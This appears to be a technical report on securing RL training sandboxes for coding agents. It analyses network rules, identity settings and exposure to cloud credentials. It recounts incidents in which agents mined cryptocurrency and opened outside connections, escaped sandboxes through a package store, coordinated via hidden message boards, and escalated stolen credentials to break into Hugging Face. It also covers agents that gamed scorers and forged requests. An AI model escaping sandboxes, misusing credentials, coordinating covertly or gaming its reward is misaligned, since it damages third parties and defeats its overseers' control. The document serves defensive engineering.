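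The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning across several runs, so it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

In the most serious case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection can let someone outside reach the machine even if the firewall blocks incoming traffic. The agent also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No one prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

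Seeking reward doesn't explain the cryptocurrency mining well, because mining doesn't make a test pass. The agent may have taken this useless action in a rollout that passed its tests, and the update may have strengthened it along with the rollout's other actions. Or the agent may have installed or run software that did the mining, which would also fit logs showing that the agent started the steps involved. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning, but doesn't report an experiment that separates these explanations.

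There is good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's activity in training, but much weaker evidence about why. In its account, the team didn't give the number of episodes involved, so readers can't calculate a rate, and it didn't mention an inherited credential. The team later created training examples that exposed the agent to unsafe options, paired with solutions that avoided them.

### What a rare event means at this scale

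Suppose that one sandbox in a million uses access in a way that causes real trouble. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the true one. Sandman created about 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, so the expected number of events is

3,100,000 × 0.000001 = 3.1.

If the sandboxes are independent, the chance that at least one causes an event is about 1 − e^(−3.1), or 95%. One of DeepSeek's deployment units serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, so at this rate it would have a similar chance of an event every day.

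The result depends heavily on which sandboxes count and on the assumed rate:

| Sandman sandboxes counted | Assumed rate | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3.1 million | 1 in a million | 3.1 | 95% |
| The 1.24 million rollout sandboxes | 1 in a million | 1.24 | 71% |
| The 120,000 rollout sandboxes exposed to the metadata endpoint | 1 in a million | 0.12 | 11% |
| The same 120,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% |

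An event can do damage only if the agent can reach something from its sandbox, so the exposed sandboxes are the most relevant group for the metadata endpoint. The 1 in 10,000 in the last row is the rate at which Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in training. That was a different model with different tasks, and getting onto the internet is not the same as using a cloud role. Still, that rate is a reason to think one in a million could be too optimistic for a determined agent.

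Sandboxes in a training run aren't independent, because many of them run the same model on the same task and start from the same template. A shortcut that works in one will probably work in others. For a given average rate of unauthorized access, this clustering lowers the chance that a training run has any incidents, but a run with one is likely to have many. Reinforcement can also raise the rate as training continues.

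Reviewing a sample of transcripts is unlikely to catch a behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts. Even a sample of 300,000 has only about a 26% chance of including it. Anthropic had a related problem with Mythos Preview. It had seen loosely similar shortcuts in training but couldn't tell how they would carry over to real work. A 24-hour round of testing before the model's release to staff missed the most concerning behaviour, which staff found only through monitored use.

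### Is most of this harmless?

A training engineer could reasonably reply that nearly all of this behaviour is local search, where the agent reads some old files or edits a test in a sandbox that the platform soon deletes. On this view, the main problem is a misleading reward, and credentials are a minor concern.

Most searches probably do end without affecting anything else, and the published rates partly support this. In *LEGO-RL*, reading the repository's history and editing tests were usually more common than downloading the fix, and both can happen entirely inside the sandbox. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught attempts to bypass restrictions, but these were often ineffective, and the model never tried to be subtle about them.

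Whether a search stays harmless depends on what the agent finds. Printing the environment variables does no damage if they hold only file paths, but it reveals the trainer's keys if an engineer has copied those keys into them. Scanning for a package mirror carries a similar risk. In Sandman's two campaigns without the outbound guard, an agent looking for a mirror could probably have found another sandbox's command daemon, and trying out the unfamiliar service could have interfered with the rollout in that sandbox.

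None of the training cases above involves an agent using an inherited cloud credential. This may mean that such use is rare, or that most sandboxes have nothing worth using. The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety, though, because a team would notice such use only if it recorded and checked the relevant requests.

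## How could an exposed credential delete or alter real infrastructure?

An exposed credential does damage only when a process uses it to send a control plane a request that changes something outside the sandbox. The agent doesn't have to break into anything, because the control plane handles the agent's request like the ones engineers and deployment scripts send every day.

### From an identity to a lasting change

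Suppose a sandbox has inherited a cloud role that can delete virtual machines. The agent is testing a repository's clean-up script, which deletes every machine it finds:

1. The script's cloud library finds the role's credentials and signs a request with them.
2. The cloud provider's control plane identifies the role and checks that its permissions cover the deletion.
3. The control plane accepts the request and records that the machines should no longer exist.
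4. The provider's systems shut down the machines and discard the data on their local disks.

The sandbox only sends the instruction to shut down the machines. The cloud provider records that instruction and carries it out, even if the trainer deletes the sandbox a second later.

The permission check covers only what the role may do, regardless of why someone is using it. Elastic, a security software company, warns that an intruder's commands may look like the activity of a legitimate service account. In a training cluster, harmful deletions could also be hard to distinguish from the constant deletion of finished sandboxes.

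Kubernetes works in a similar way. It stores a record of the objects that should exist, and background programs called controllers keep changing the cluster to match. If a pod managed by a controller crashes, the controller replaces it. But if someone deletes the record that specifies the pod, even by mistake, the controllers remove the pod and don't bring it back.

An agent's access can outlast its sandbox even if its original credentials expire. A pod's Kubernetes token stops working soon after the pod is deleted, but an account or another pod that the agent created with that token remains, and the new pod can have its own token.

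Whether the owner can reverse a change depends mostly on which protections they set up beforehand. Versioning keeps the old content when someone replaces or deletes a stored file. A storage snapshot is a copy from one moment, and a deletion delay makes the provider wait a set period before erasing a deleted item.

| Change | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a pod | The owner can start a new one, but its memory and local files are gone |
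| Deleting a disk | Only from an earlier snapshot, or during a deletion delay |
| Overwriting a stored file | Only from an old version, a snapshot or another copy |
| Deleting an encryption key | Only during a deletion delay; afterwards, nobody can read the data it protected |
| Creating an account or a role binding | Yes, once someone finds it, but not what the account did in the meantime |
| Copying data or a key | The owner can replace a key but can't take back the data |

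These protections also depend on permissions, because an identity that can turn off versioning or delete snapshots can remove the means of recovery before doing anything else.

### Three identities in one cluster

A hypothetical company has been training a coding agent for ten days on 64 GPUs, using 10 × 24 × 64 = 15,360 GPU-hours. Every four hours, the trainer saves a checkpoint containing the model's parameters and whatever else it needs to resume. Through a configuration mistake, the company's sandboxes inherit one of three identities.

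| Identity | What the company could lose | What brings it back | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node role that only pulls images | The secrecy of its private images | Nothing | It continues, but its scores may become misleading |
| Trainer's account that can delete every pod in its namespace | Running processes and the files inside the pods | Nothing | It restarts from the last checkpoint and loses up to 256 GPU-hours |
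| Storage role that can overwrite checkpoints | Some or all of the checkpoints | Old versions or a separate snapshot | It loses up to 15,360 GPU-hours if no good copy remains |

The node role can't delete or change anything, but an agent could use it to download any image the role can read. If an image contains a reference answer, the agent can copy it and earn the full reward. Training would then reinforce this behaviour, and the team might have to return to a checkpoint from before the copying began. If an image contains a forgotten key, the team has to replace the key.

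Most real node roles are broader than this. A node also needs a cluster identity to run its pods, and that identity can provide access to others.

With the trainer's account, the agent could delete the trainer if the two share a namespace. Kubernetes keeps no old versions or snapshots of pods. Because Sandman's sandboxes disappear along with the trainer's pod, one request could end every rollout in progress. Yan and colleagues report that the runs in their largest campaign needed up to 1,728 simultaneous rollouts.

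The hypothetical run would then restart from its last checkpoint. It would lose at most 4 × 64 = 256 GPU-hours, or 128 on average if the deletion comes at a random time. Any other team's pods in the same namespace would be deleted too.

Deleting only some pods could do harm that is harder to notice. Sandman's trainer retries grading when it recognizes an infrastructure failure, and replaces the attempt if the retries produce no result. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, three of the failing attempts lose their grading pods, and a trainer replaces those three with new attempts that each have a 25% chance of passing. The expected pass rate rises from 25% to about 34%, although the model hasn't improved. To do this deliberately, an agent would need to know which grading pods were about to report a failure. Accidental deletions would affect both passing and failing attempts, so they would mostly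 waste time.

The storage role is the most dangerous of the three identities because the company needs checkpoints to recover from other failures. If an agent overwrites every checkpoint and the storage keeps no old versions, the run has to start again. A deletion delay wouldn't help because it doesn't apply to overwrites. A daily snapshot would limit the loss to about a day of training, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Versioning would save almost everything if the role can't delete old versions.

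A damaged checkpoint may also go unnoticed until the trainer next tries to load it. If the storage keeps old versions for seven days and an agent overwrites a checkpoint that the team doesn't need until nine days later, the good version will be gone. If the altered file still loads, the run may continue from the wrong parameters without any error. Some checkpoint formats can also run code when a program loads them, so an altered file could give model-written code access to the trainer's account.

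### How agents entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating, not training, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

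Hugging Face published its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the account's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. In August, OpenAI published its own technical report, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

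OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for this store. On 26 June, agents combined that credential with an unknown flaw in the store's software to gain administrator access to the store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and blocked the vulnerable function. On 8 July, agents found another way to reach the internet through the store.

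The agents also used the store to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that took part in these exchanges and about 700 that joined the attack.

The agents used the internet to take over a publicly accessible code-testing application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They then uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face designed to exploit the software that processes datasets. This software ran in a production Kubernetes pod. One flaw in it exposed the contents of local files, including the pod's environment variables, which held secrets and tokens. A second flaw let the agents run commands in the pod.

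According to Elastic, the agents had earlier tried to reach cloud metadata by having the software fetch it, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. Once they could run commands inside the pod, their own code could send the request, so the list no longer protected the metadata endpoint. OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. A control script on these workers sent back temporary credentials for the nodes' roles.

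### The identities that widened their reach

The agents used several software vulnerabilities to get this far, but inside Hugging Face they relied mainly on credentials. Two summaries of the company's account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, describe the steps that followed. The table combines them with OpenAI's report.

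| Identity or key | How the agents got it | What it let them reach |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the pod's environment | Reading local files through the first flaw | Some production services and cloud storage |
| Role of the node | Asking the metadata endpoint | The node's own identity in Kubernetes |
| Service accounts for the storage driver | Requesting tokens as the node | Creating pods, then root access to a node |
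| Account of a shared connector | Reading a secret with a worker's service-account token | Administrator rights in more than one cluster |
| Key for the company's private network | Reading stored credentials | 181 devices on that network |
| Credential for a GitHub app | Collecting it from Hugging Face's systems | Write access to private source code |

The node role on its own gave limited access. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained node credentials from one worker and could read information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes denied the agent's requests to list more of the cluster or read its secrets.

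Other agents used a node's identity to request service account tokens, which a node legitimately needs for the pods it runs. According to trackr.live, the accounts belonged to the driver that connects storage to pods, which had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The site's reliability is unclear, but its account fits OpenAI's, in which agents examined the driver's permissions and used the token-request interface to gain root access to a node. An agent created a pod with the node's whole disk attached, which gave it control of the node and of other workloads there.

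The most powerful identity belonged to a connector that Hugging Face shared between clusters. Someone had mistakenly put its account in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. noze puts more weight on this configuration error than on any of the unknown vulnerabilities that the agents used, and the sequence of events supports that judgement. Permission to read one secret was enough for a worker's access to grow from one pod to several clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single pod to having administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

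These identities belonged to Hugging Face's workers, not to the agents' sandboxes. But model-written code ran in an ordinary pod that had inherited its node's role and a service account, as it would in a badly configured training sandbox. The agents needed an exploit to get into that pod, while an agent in training starts inside its pod.

### What the agents changed, and what they left alone

The agents had enough access to do much more damage than they did. According to noze, they read an internal database but never wrote to it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), and reports that the company's published packages and container images were clean. According to the later summary of the intrusion, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets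 that appeared to relate to security benchmarks.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do and was somewhat cautious. That caution came from the agents and their goal, since their administrator rights did not restrict them to reading.

Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence, because they read about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. However, Wijk and colleagues caution that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Deleting Hugging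 Face's data would not have helped with either goal.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents changed source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits or branches. OpenAI later reported that its agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and triggered an automated workflow. Someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch before the change reached production. OpenAI's version is more likely to be right, since it is more specific and the company had little reason to invent a change.

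Undoing the intrusion took more than ending the agents' runs. The control script on the workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, so it didn't depend on the sandbox that had installed it. The agents built a group of self-restarting pods across eleven nodes, so deleting the pods alone would not have been enough. They had also taken a key that signs identity tokens, and anyone with such a key can make valid tokens until the owner replaces it.

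Hugging Face rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the credentials. Finding every stolen credential was difficult because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team had to reproduce the agents' encoding to find the others. If a team replaces only the credentials it can easily see in its logs, stolen ones may keep working.

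### What remained in OpenAI's own cluster

Some of the agents' changes to OpenAI's infrastructure also remained after the runs ended. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate these changes, so the only evidence comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package store's cache, along with other material. The new agents ran on a different internal model, but they could still decrypt the key and create a new administrator token. The leftover files were enough for them to regain the same access, even if the earlier agents were no longer running.

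Agents used the renewed access to reach OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service, where they became cluster administrators. They obtained credentials for the systems that manage OpenAI's secrets and cloud identities. With these, they created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to internal services, and opened them to the public internet. OpenAI says this may have exposed a limited part of the infrastructure behind its sandboxes. A load balancer is a separate cloud resource, so it remains after the sandbox, pod and node that led to its creation are gone.

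An agent also placed its own container image in the package store's cache under the name of a trusted one, so any sandbox that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload received it. The same risk applies to the first identity in the hypothetical cluster, which can only pull images but still depends on whoever can change them.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed six pods and 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 repositories in the package store that the agents had used for messages. This was not enough to restore confidence in the system, so OpenAI also began a full rebuild of the cluster, managed Kubernetes environment, database and storage.

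Five days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference involving the research model and the models derived from it. It didn't report losing any checkpoints. A shutdown like this affects a training team more than a deleted pod, which loses only the work since the last checkpoint. A run can also end because the team no longer trusts the model or the infrastructure.

### Deletion in training and in everyday use

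In the training incidents that OpenAI and Alibaba describe, no agent used a credential to delete cloud infrastructure. The damage on DeepSeek's platform, which serves both training and evaluation, was to filesystems and kernels.

OpenAI does describe agents in training that used credentials in unintended ways or left lasting changes behind:

- On 8 May, an agent tried to make the package store fetch online files that its task needed. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store.
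- On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file. It left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it.
- On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file found a Hugging Face user's token that someone had exposed publicly, and used it to search for the file there.

OpenAI provided the credential for the package store so that agents could install software; it was not an inherited cloud role. But agents also used it to write messages that other agents could read after the original rollout had ended, and these grew into a message board. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack while agents had this board and unintended internet access. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

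Heavy use by agents in an evaluation also made the shared store unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. Many research workloads relied on the store for packages, so an outage like this can disrupt other work even if nobody deletes anything. OpenAI doesn't say whether the outage delayed any training runs.

The clearest destructive cases come from deployed agents that did not have to steal a credential. Claude Code erased a user's home directory, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview took down other people's evaluations at Anthropic.

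Both agents had a user who could notice the damage at the time. In training, an agent's actions may go unexamined for much longer. Only after the July incident did OpenAI review millions of past rollouts and measure how much some of this behaviour had increased during training. An agent in training could also have deleted something without the team realising, because they blamed a crash or an ordinary clean-up job.

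## Which network settings close these paths?

A network rule around the sandbox can stop an agent from collecting a credential at a metadata endpoint and from using one it already holds, whatever identity the sandbox has inherited.

The rule can list either what to block or what to allow. A block list can miss the endpoint's IPv6 address or an internal service that nobody thought to add. Denying outbound traffic by default is safer because it blocks every connection the sandbox tries to open, except to listed destinations. If another team later adds a database to the network, sandboxes can't reach it, and nobody has to update a rule.

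Sandman's list can be empty because its sandboxes only reply to the trainer, but LEGO-RL's list has to include at least the inference server.

### Four places to enforce the rule

Published training systems put the rule in different places. Sandman sets it inside each pod, DeepSeek's platform filters traffic in the node's kernel, and LEGO-RL uses a privileged container that runs beside the agent's. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the data company Snowflake and three American universities developed to train small coding models. The system enforces the rule in the cluster's network plugin, the software that gives each pod its address and carries its traffic.

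| Where the rule is | Who can change it | Does it cover the metadata address? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the pod, set at start-up (Sandman) | Whoever creates the pod, but not the sandbox's own processes | Yes | The pod can get metadata tokens and connect to other services on the cluster |
| Cluster network plugin (Arctic-SWE) | Whoever manages the cluster's network rules | Yes | A check at start-up ends the rollout if a metadata address answers |
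| Node's kernel, one program per sandbox (DeepSeek) | The platform, on instructions from the training framework | Yes, unless someone lists the address as allowed | The sandbox would have whatever access the node's network gives it |
| Privileged sidecar (LEGO-RL) | The sidecar, but not the agent | Only if the sidecar's rules block it | It depends on whether the agent can start before the sidecar is ready |

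### Inside the pod

Sandman lets the model's commands run as root, the administrator account. Those commands still can't change the guard, because Linux divides root's power into separate permissions called capabilities, and root in an ordinary container lacks the one needed to change network rules.

Sandman gives that capability only to the two short-lived containers that run before the task container. They write the rules into the network settings that all the pod's containers share, and the rules stay in force after they exit. Yan and colleagues report that the outbound guard blocks everything except replies and traffic within the pod, so it also blocks name lookups. Guarded pods also lose access to raw sockets, which let a program build its own network packets.

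Kubernetes doesn't start a pod's main container until its start-up containers have succeeded, so if the outbound rules fail to install, the sandbox doesn't start. But a pod created without those start-up containers starts normally, with no outbound restrictions and, because of its node's hop limit, access to metadata tokens.

A training team can set up this kind of guard without managing the cluster's network, which suits Sandman because its service account can't create network policies. But the cluster must allow pods that request the network capability, and many clusters with strict security settings reject them. A process that escaped the container to the node through a flaw in the shared kernel could also get around the rules.

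### In the cluster's network plugin

The network plugin applies its rules outside the pod, so they don't depend on the permissions of the pod's containers. In Snowflake's system, the plugin denies direct outbound traffic and access to cloud metadata by default. Liu and colleagues leave two destinations open, a tunnel back to the trainer and a package proxy that requires a login and accepts only sandboxes. The same rules apply in training and evaluation.

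Liu and colleagues also tested what an agent does without these restrictions. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B model on 60 trials from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of harder software tasks, in an evaluation with no training. With an open network and the repository's full history, the model solved 39 tasks but used a shortcut in 19 of them. It found the official fix in the repository's history in 17 trials and fetched source code over the network in 7, with some overlap. When the team closed both routes, the model solved 30 tasks, and the audit found no shortcuts.

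The team closed both routes at once, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the network rule alone. Most of the shortcuts used files already in the sandbox, which a network rule can't block. Liu and colleagues cite a different result from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In its audit of 731 evaluation runs, 57% of the shortcuts came from finding the official fix on the public web and only 9% from the repository's history.

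In evaluation, a team can correct an inflated score by closing the route and rerunning the test. In training, however, a model that earned rewards by downloading fixes has learned to do so and, as Liu and colleagues point out, has to be retrained. The team therefore needs to set the network rule before the first rollout.

### What Kubernetes network policies leave open

The standard way to request rules from a plugin is a Kubernetes network policy, which selects the pods it covers by their labels. The Kubernetes documentation describes several limits of these policies that matter for sandboxes.

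A Kubernetes network policy takes effect only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it. Kubernetes accepts and stores a policy even if the plugin doesn't support policies, so an engineer who lists the cluster's policies would see the rule and could reasonably believe that it works.

Policies also don't block traffic between a pod and its own node. Even if all its other connections are blocked, a sandbox may still reach the kubelet or any other program listening on the node's network. This matters most when the node does other sensitive work, as at Snowflake, where sandboxes run on the same machine as the trainer and inference servers to use its spare processors and memory. Liu and colleagues report that a sandbox can reach only the tunnel and the package proxy, which is stricter than a standard policy guarantees. Their start-up check tests only the metadata addresses, so it wouldn't detect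 an open port elsewhere on the node.

The same exception could affect container credentials. EKS Pod Identity delivers them through an agent that runs on each node, and a plugin may treat requests to that agent as local traffic. The metadata endpoint on an ordinary AWS instance doesn't run on the node, so a policy that denies outbound traffic should normally cover it. However, many plugins don't apply policies to pods that use the node's network.

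A pod that no network policy selects can send traffic anywhere. Once a policy restricts the pod's outbound traffic, the pod can reach any destination that at least one policy allows, and no policy can block what another allows. For example, if a training team denies all outbound traffic from its sandboxes and a colleague later adds a policy that lets every pod in the namespace reach a monitoring server, the sandboxes can reach that server too. Keeping sandboxes in their own namespace makes this less likely.

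A pod may also be briefly unprotected if it starts before the network plugin has finished processing a new policy. A team that creates the policy together with its first thousand sandboxes could leave some of them open this way. The team can avoid this by creating the policy in advance and testing it before the run starts.

### In the node's kernel

On DeepSeek's platform, each node runs a component called the edge, which creates sandboxes. Before launching a sandbox, the edge loads a small filter program for it through eBPF, a Linux feature for running checked programs inside the kernel. The filter compares each packet's address, port and protocol with a list of allowed destinations and rejects packets that don't match. It runs outside the sandbox where the agent's commands run.

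The training framework sets each task's list of allowed web domains or package mirrors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a sandbox may use the main index of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. The platform can also change the list while the sandbox is running, because a task's stages may need different access, such as a mirror for installing dependencies but not for fixing the bug. Closing the mirror before the agent starts would leave the agent less to search.

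If network rules can change during a rollout, the sandbox must not be able to request the change. DeepSeek's platform checks a caller's permission before carrying out management requests, which matters because some of its agents tried to forge requests from the platform's users.

DeepSeek runs most sandboxes on its own machines, where a cloud metadata endpoint is not a concern. When those machines are more than 80% busy, the platform sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one deployment unit, 200 such machines absorb about 30% of the overflow at peak times. A block list written for the company's own machines could easily omit the metadata address. An allow list blocks that address by default in both places, provided that the platform applies the same filters on the rented machines.

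Many websites share addresses because they use the same hosting or content-delivery company, so a filter that allows one site by its address may also let the sandbox reach others. This is less of a problem for an internal mirror with its own address.

Network rules also don't cover local sockets, the special files that programs on the same machine use to communicate. These include the container runtime's socket and the sockets of DeepSeek's own command programs. DeepSeek restricts access to them with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and sockets a program may use, even if it runs as root.

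### In a privileged sidecar

A sidecar is a container that runs beside a pod's main container and shares its network address. In *LEGO-RL*, a privileged sidecar controls the sandbox's network restrictions, and the agent can't modify it. The framework also works with Docker and cloud container services, so it can't rely on every installation having a network plugin that enforces policies.

Sandman's start-up containers exit before any model-written code runs, whereas a sidecar keeps running throughout the rollout. The sidecar can therefore adjust the network rules between stages. But it is also a privileged program running alongside model-written code, and a flaw in it could give the agent control of those rules.

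The effect of a sidecar crash depends on how the sidecar controls traffic. If it writes rules into the kernel, those rules normally survive the crash. If it relays the traffic itself and the sandbox has no other route, the crash cuts the connection. If the sandbox's direct route stays open and the agent's programs use the sidecar only by default, the sandbox is exposed.

Kubernetes doesn't normally wait for one ordinary container in a pod to finish setting up before it starts the next, so an agent could run its first commands before the rules exist. A team that relies on a sidecar for protection should use the Kubernetes feature that starts it before the main container, and should also check that the rules are in place.

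### Proxy settings are not a barrier

Many programs read the address of a web proxy from environment variables. A training team can set these variables so that package managers and other ordinary software in the sandbox send their traffic through an approved proxy. The variables don't block other routes, though they can appear to because all traffic goes through the proxy during normal work.

But programs can ignore these variables, and the agent can see and remove them. Liu and colleagues write, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." Their sandboxes also use a package proxy, but the network plugin blocks direct connections, so an agent that removes the proxy settings loses access to packages and gains nothing.

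The same test applies to any protection configured inside the sandbox. Once the rollout starts, the agent can change shell profile settings, package manager configuration and command aliases by editing the files that contain them.

### What the guards cost in time

Sandman's median time to create a single sandbox was 2.2 seconds without the guards and 3.7 seconds with both. Yan and colleagues measured the two guards together, so the extra 1.5 seconds includes any time the inbound guard added.

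Large bursts were also slower with the guards on. In tests with 10,000 requests and the same creation rate, three runs without guards delivered every sandbox in 237–282 seconds, while the one run with both guards took 315 seconds. Half the sandboxes were ready after 100–104 seconds without guards and after 154 seconds with them. With only one guarded run, the size of the difference is uncertain.

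For a rollout sandbox, the delay is small compared with the work that follows. An average attempt in LEGO-RL, a different system, took about 920 seconds, so a 1.5-second delay would be less than 0.2% of that time. A similar delay would be a much larger share of grading, since half of LEGO-RL's test runs finished in about 4 seconds.

Yan and colleagues' training measurements show the same pattern. They traced which delays held up the model's updates in one production campaign and three controlled experiments. All three experiments used the outbound guard. Waiting for rollout sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time per update. Waiting for grading sandboxes took 4.5% and 6.0% in the two experiments that created a new pod for each grading. Much of the grading wait was ordinary creation time, such as downloading images, so the guard's share must be smaller.

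Preparing guarded grading pods in advance can hide the delay, but the idle pods reserve processors and memory. In Sandman's experiments, a pool of ready pods cut the typical wait for grading from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but increased reserved processor time about 2.5-fold. The runs did not show that this made training steadily faster. A team mainly concerned with the guard's cost would probably do better to accept the extra seconds.

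An in-pod guard can also limit the choice of sandbox, since gVisor only partly supports Sandman's packet filter. A team that wants gVisor's software kernel could put its network rule in the network plugin or the node's kernel, because rules there act outside the sandbox.

### Tests that need the internet

Blocking outbound traffic can make a correct patch fail. Yan and colleagues graded the official patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different combinations of eight settings, including network access, memory and time zone. Blocking outbound traffic changed the verdict for 11 patches, or 2.2%. The verdicts for four more patches depended on processor settings.

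Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in the same collection and excluded nine tasks. The tests for these tasks send files to a public test server, post text to a sharing site or check live web links. Each task could be solved with network access but timed out in every run without it. The two teams worked separately and used different methods but reached similar figures, so about 2% of tasks in this collection probably have this problem. Other collections may contain more such tasks.

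This kind of failure harms training because a correct attempt gets no reward. If the test fails only for patches that take a particular approach, training may steer the model away from a good solution.

The simplest remedy is to grade each task's official patch under the training run's exact network settings before the run starts. Sandman now does this and also checks that an empty patch fails. The two checks take 0.06–0.14 pod-hours per task. The trainer can then drop a task whose official patch fails, or an engineer can repair the task. LEGO-RL avoids some of these failures by packing the tests' dependencies into the task image.

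Liu and colleagues instead block outbound traffic while the agent works on SWE-bench Pro and provide a proxy for dependencies during grading, which let them keep all 731 tasks. But grading runs the model's patch, so model-written code can reach the proxy. The proxy therefore needs restrictions as strict as those on one the agent can use directly.

When a few tests need the internet, dropping those tasks does far less harm than turning off the guard for the whole run, which would open every sandbox. Based on the figures above, dropping them would remove roughly one task in fifty.

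### What a permitted service can reach

An allow list controls where the sandbox connects, but a permitted service may have wider access. If the sandbox can make that service fetch something, the sandbox can indirectly use that access.

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July 2026 through the package store that their sandboxes were allowed to use. The sandboxes' network rule worked as intended, but the store had internet access so it could download packages, and agents that controlled the store could use that access.

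A permitted service can cause trouble without a security flaw. The Go package services that DeepSeek's agents used to fetch existing code were working normally. A package mirror that fetches any public project on request gives the sandbox access to much of the world's open-source code.

The service therefore needs network limits of its own. A package store that only has to copy from three public registries should be able to reach those three and nothing else. It is safer still to fill the store with a fixed set of packages before training and block its outbound access during the run. Agents then can't use the store to fetch anything new, or to reach the internet if they take control of it. The team has to decide in advance which packages its tasks need, which is harder when agents may choose their own libraries.

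The store shouldn't be able to reach the trainer, cloud control plane or metadata endpoint either. A service on an ordinary node may have inherited that node's role, and an agent that compromises the service gets that role's access even if its own sandbox is well guarded. Sandboxes should have read-only access to the store. OpenAI's agents used their store to leave messages for each other, which would have been much harder if the store had refused uploads from sandboxes.

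The same reasoning applies to the inference server that LEGO-RL's sandboxes have to reach and to the tunnel in Snowflake's system. Both connect model-written code to machines that the training run depends on. The sandbox should be able to send only model requests over these connections, so the port it uses shouldn't also accept management commands.

Engineers can easily overlook name lookup because most software needs it and they rarely think of it as a service. A cluster's name server usually forwards names it doesn't recognize to outside servers, so lookups can carry data out of a sandbox that has no other route, as BeyondTrust showed on AgentCore. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past name-lookup filtering and reached an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* by the Press Trust of India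 (2026).

Sandman avoids the problem by blocking DNS lookups along with everything else. A sandbox that needs only an inference server and a package store can also do without lookups if the team puts those two addresses in the sandbox's hosts file. If a task requires lookups, the name server should answer only for approved names and refuse to forward queries for any others.

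## Which identity settings make an exposed credential harmless?

A credential allows only the actions its permissions cover. If an agent obtains a token with no permissions, the control plane rejects its requests, so identity settings still protect the infrastructure when a network rule is missing.

When Amazon's team checked six Sandman pods labelled as having no outbound access, all six could reach the internet, because the software that created them had applied the label without installing the outbound guard. Yan and colleagues report that the software no longer does this. Sandman's pods carry no service-account token, so a pod without the guard has no Kubernetes account to misuse, though it may still reach the node's AWS role.

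The most effective settings remove the credential or its permissions. Others limit how far the damage can spread or make it reversible.

### Removing the Kubernetes token

Most sandboxes don't need a service-account token, and an operator can turn it off on the account, on the pod, or on both. The pod's setting overrides the account's, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so turning the token off for an account doesn't protect a sandbox whose template turns it on. A running pod also can't switch to another service account, so correcting the template protects only new sandboxes.

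Removing the token doesn't block all access to the API server. The server can treat a request without a token as coming from an anonymous user, and an operator may have given that user permissions. Kubernetes itself gave anonymous users more access before version 1.14. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, part of its best-practice guide for EKS, warns that upgrading an old cluster doesn't remove that extra access.

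If a pod's service account has an AWS role attached, EKS also gives the pod a separate token for that role, even when the ordinary Kubernetes token is turned off. Sandboxes should therefore run under their own service account, with no Kubernetes permissions and no AWS role.

### Reducing the node's role

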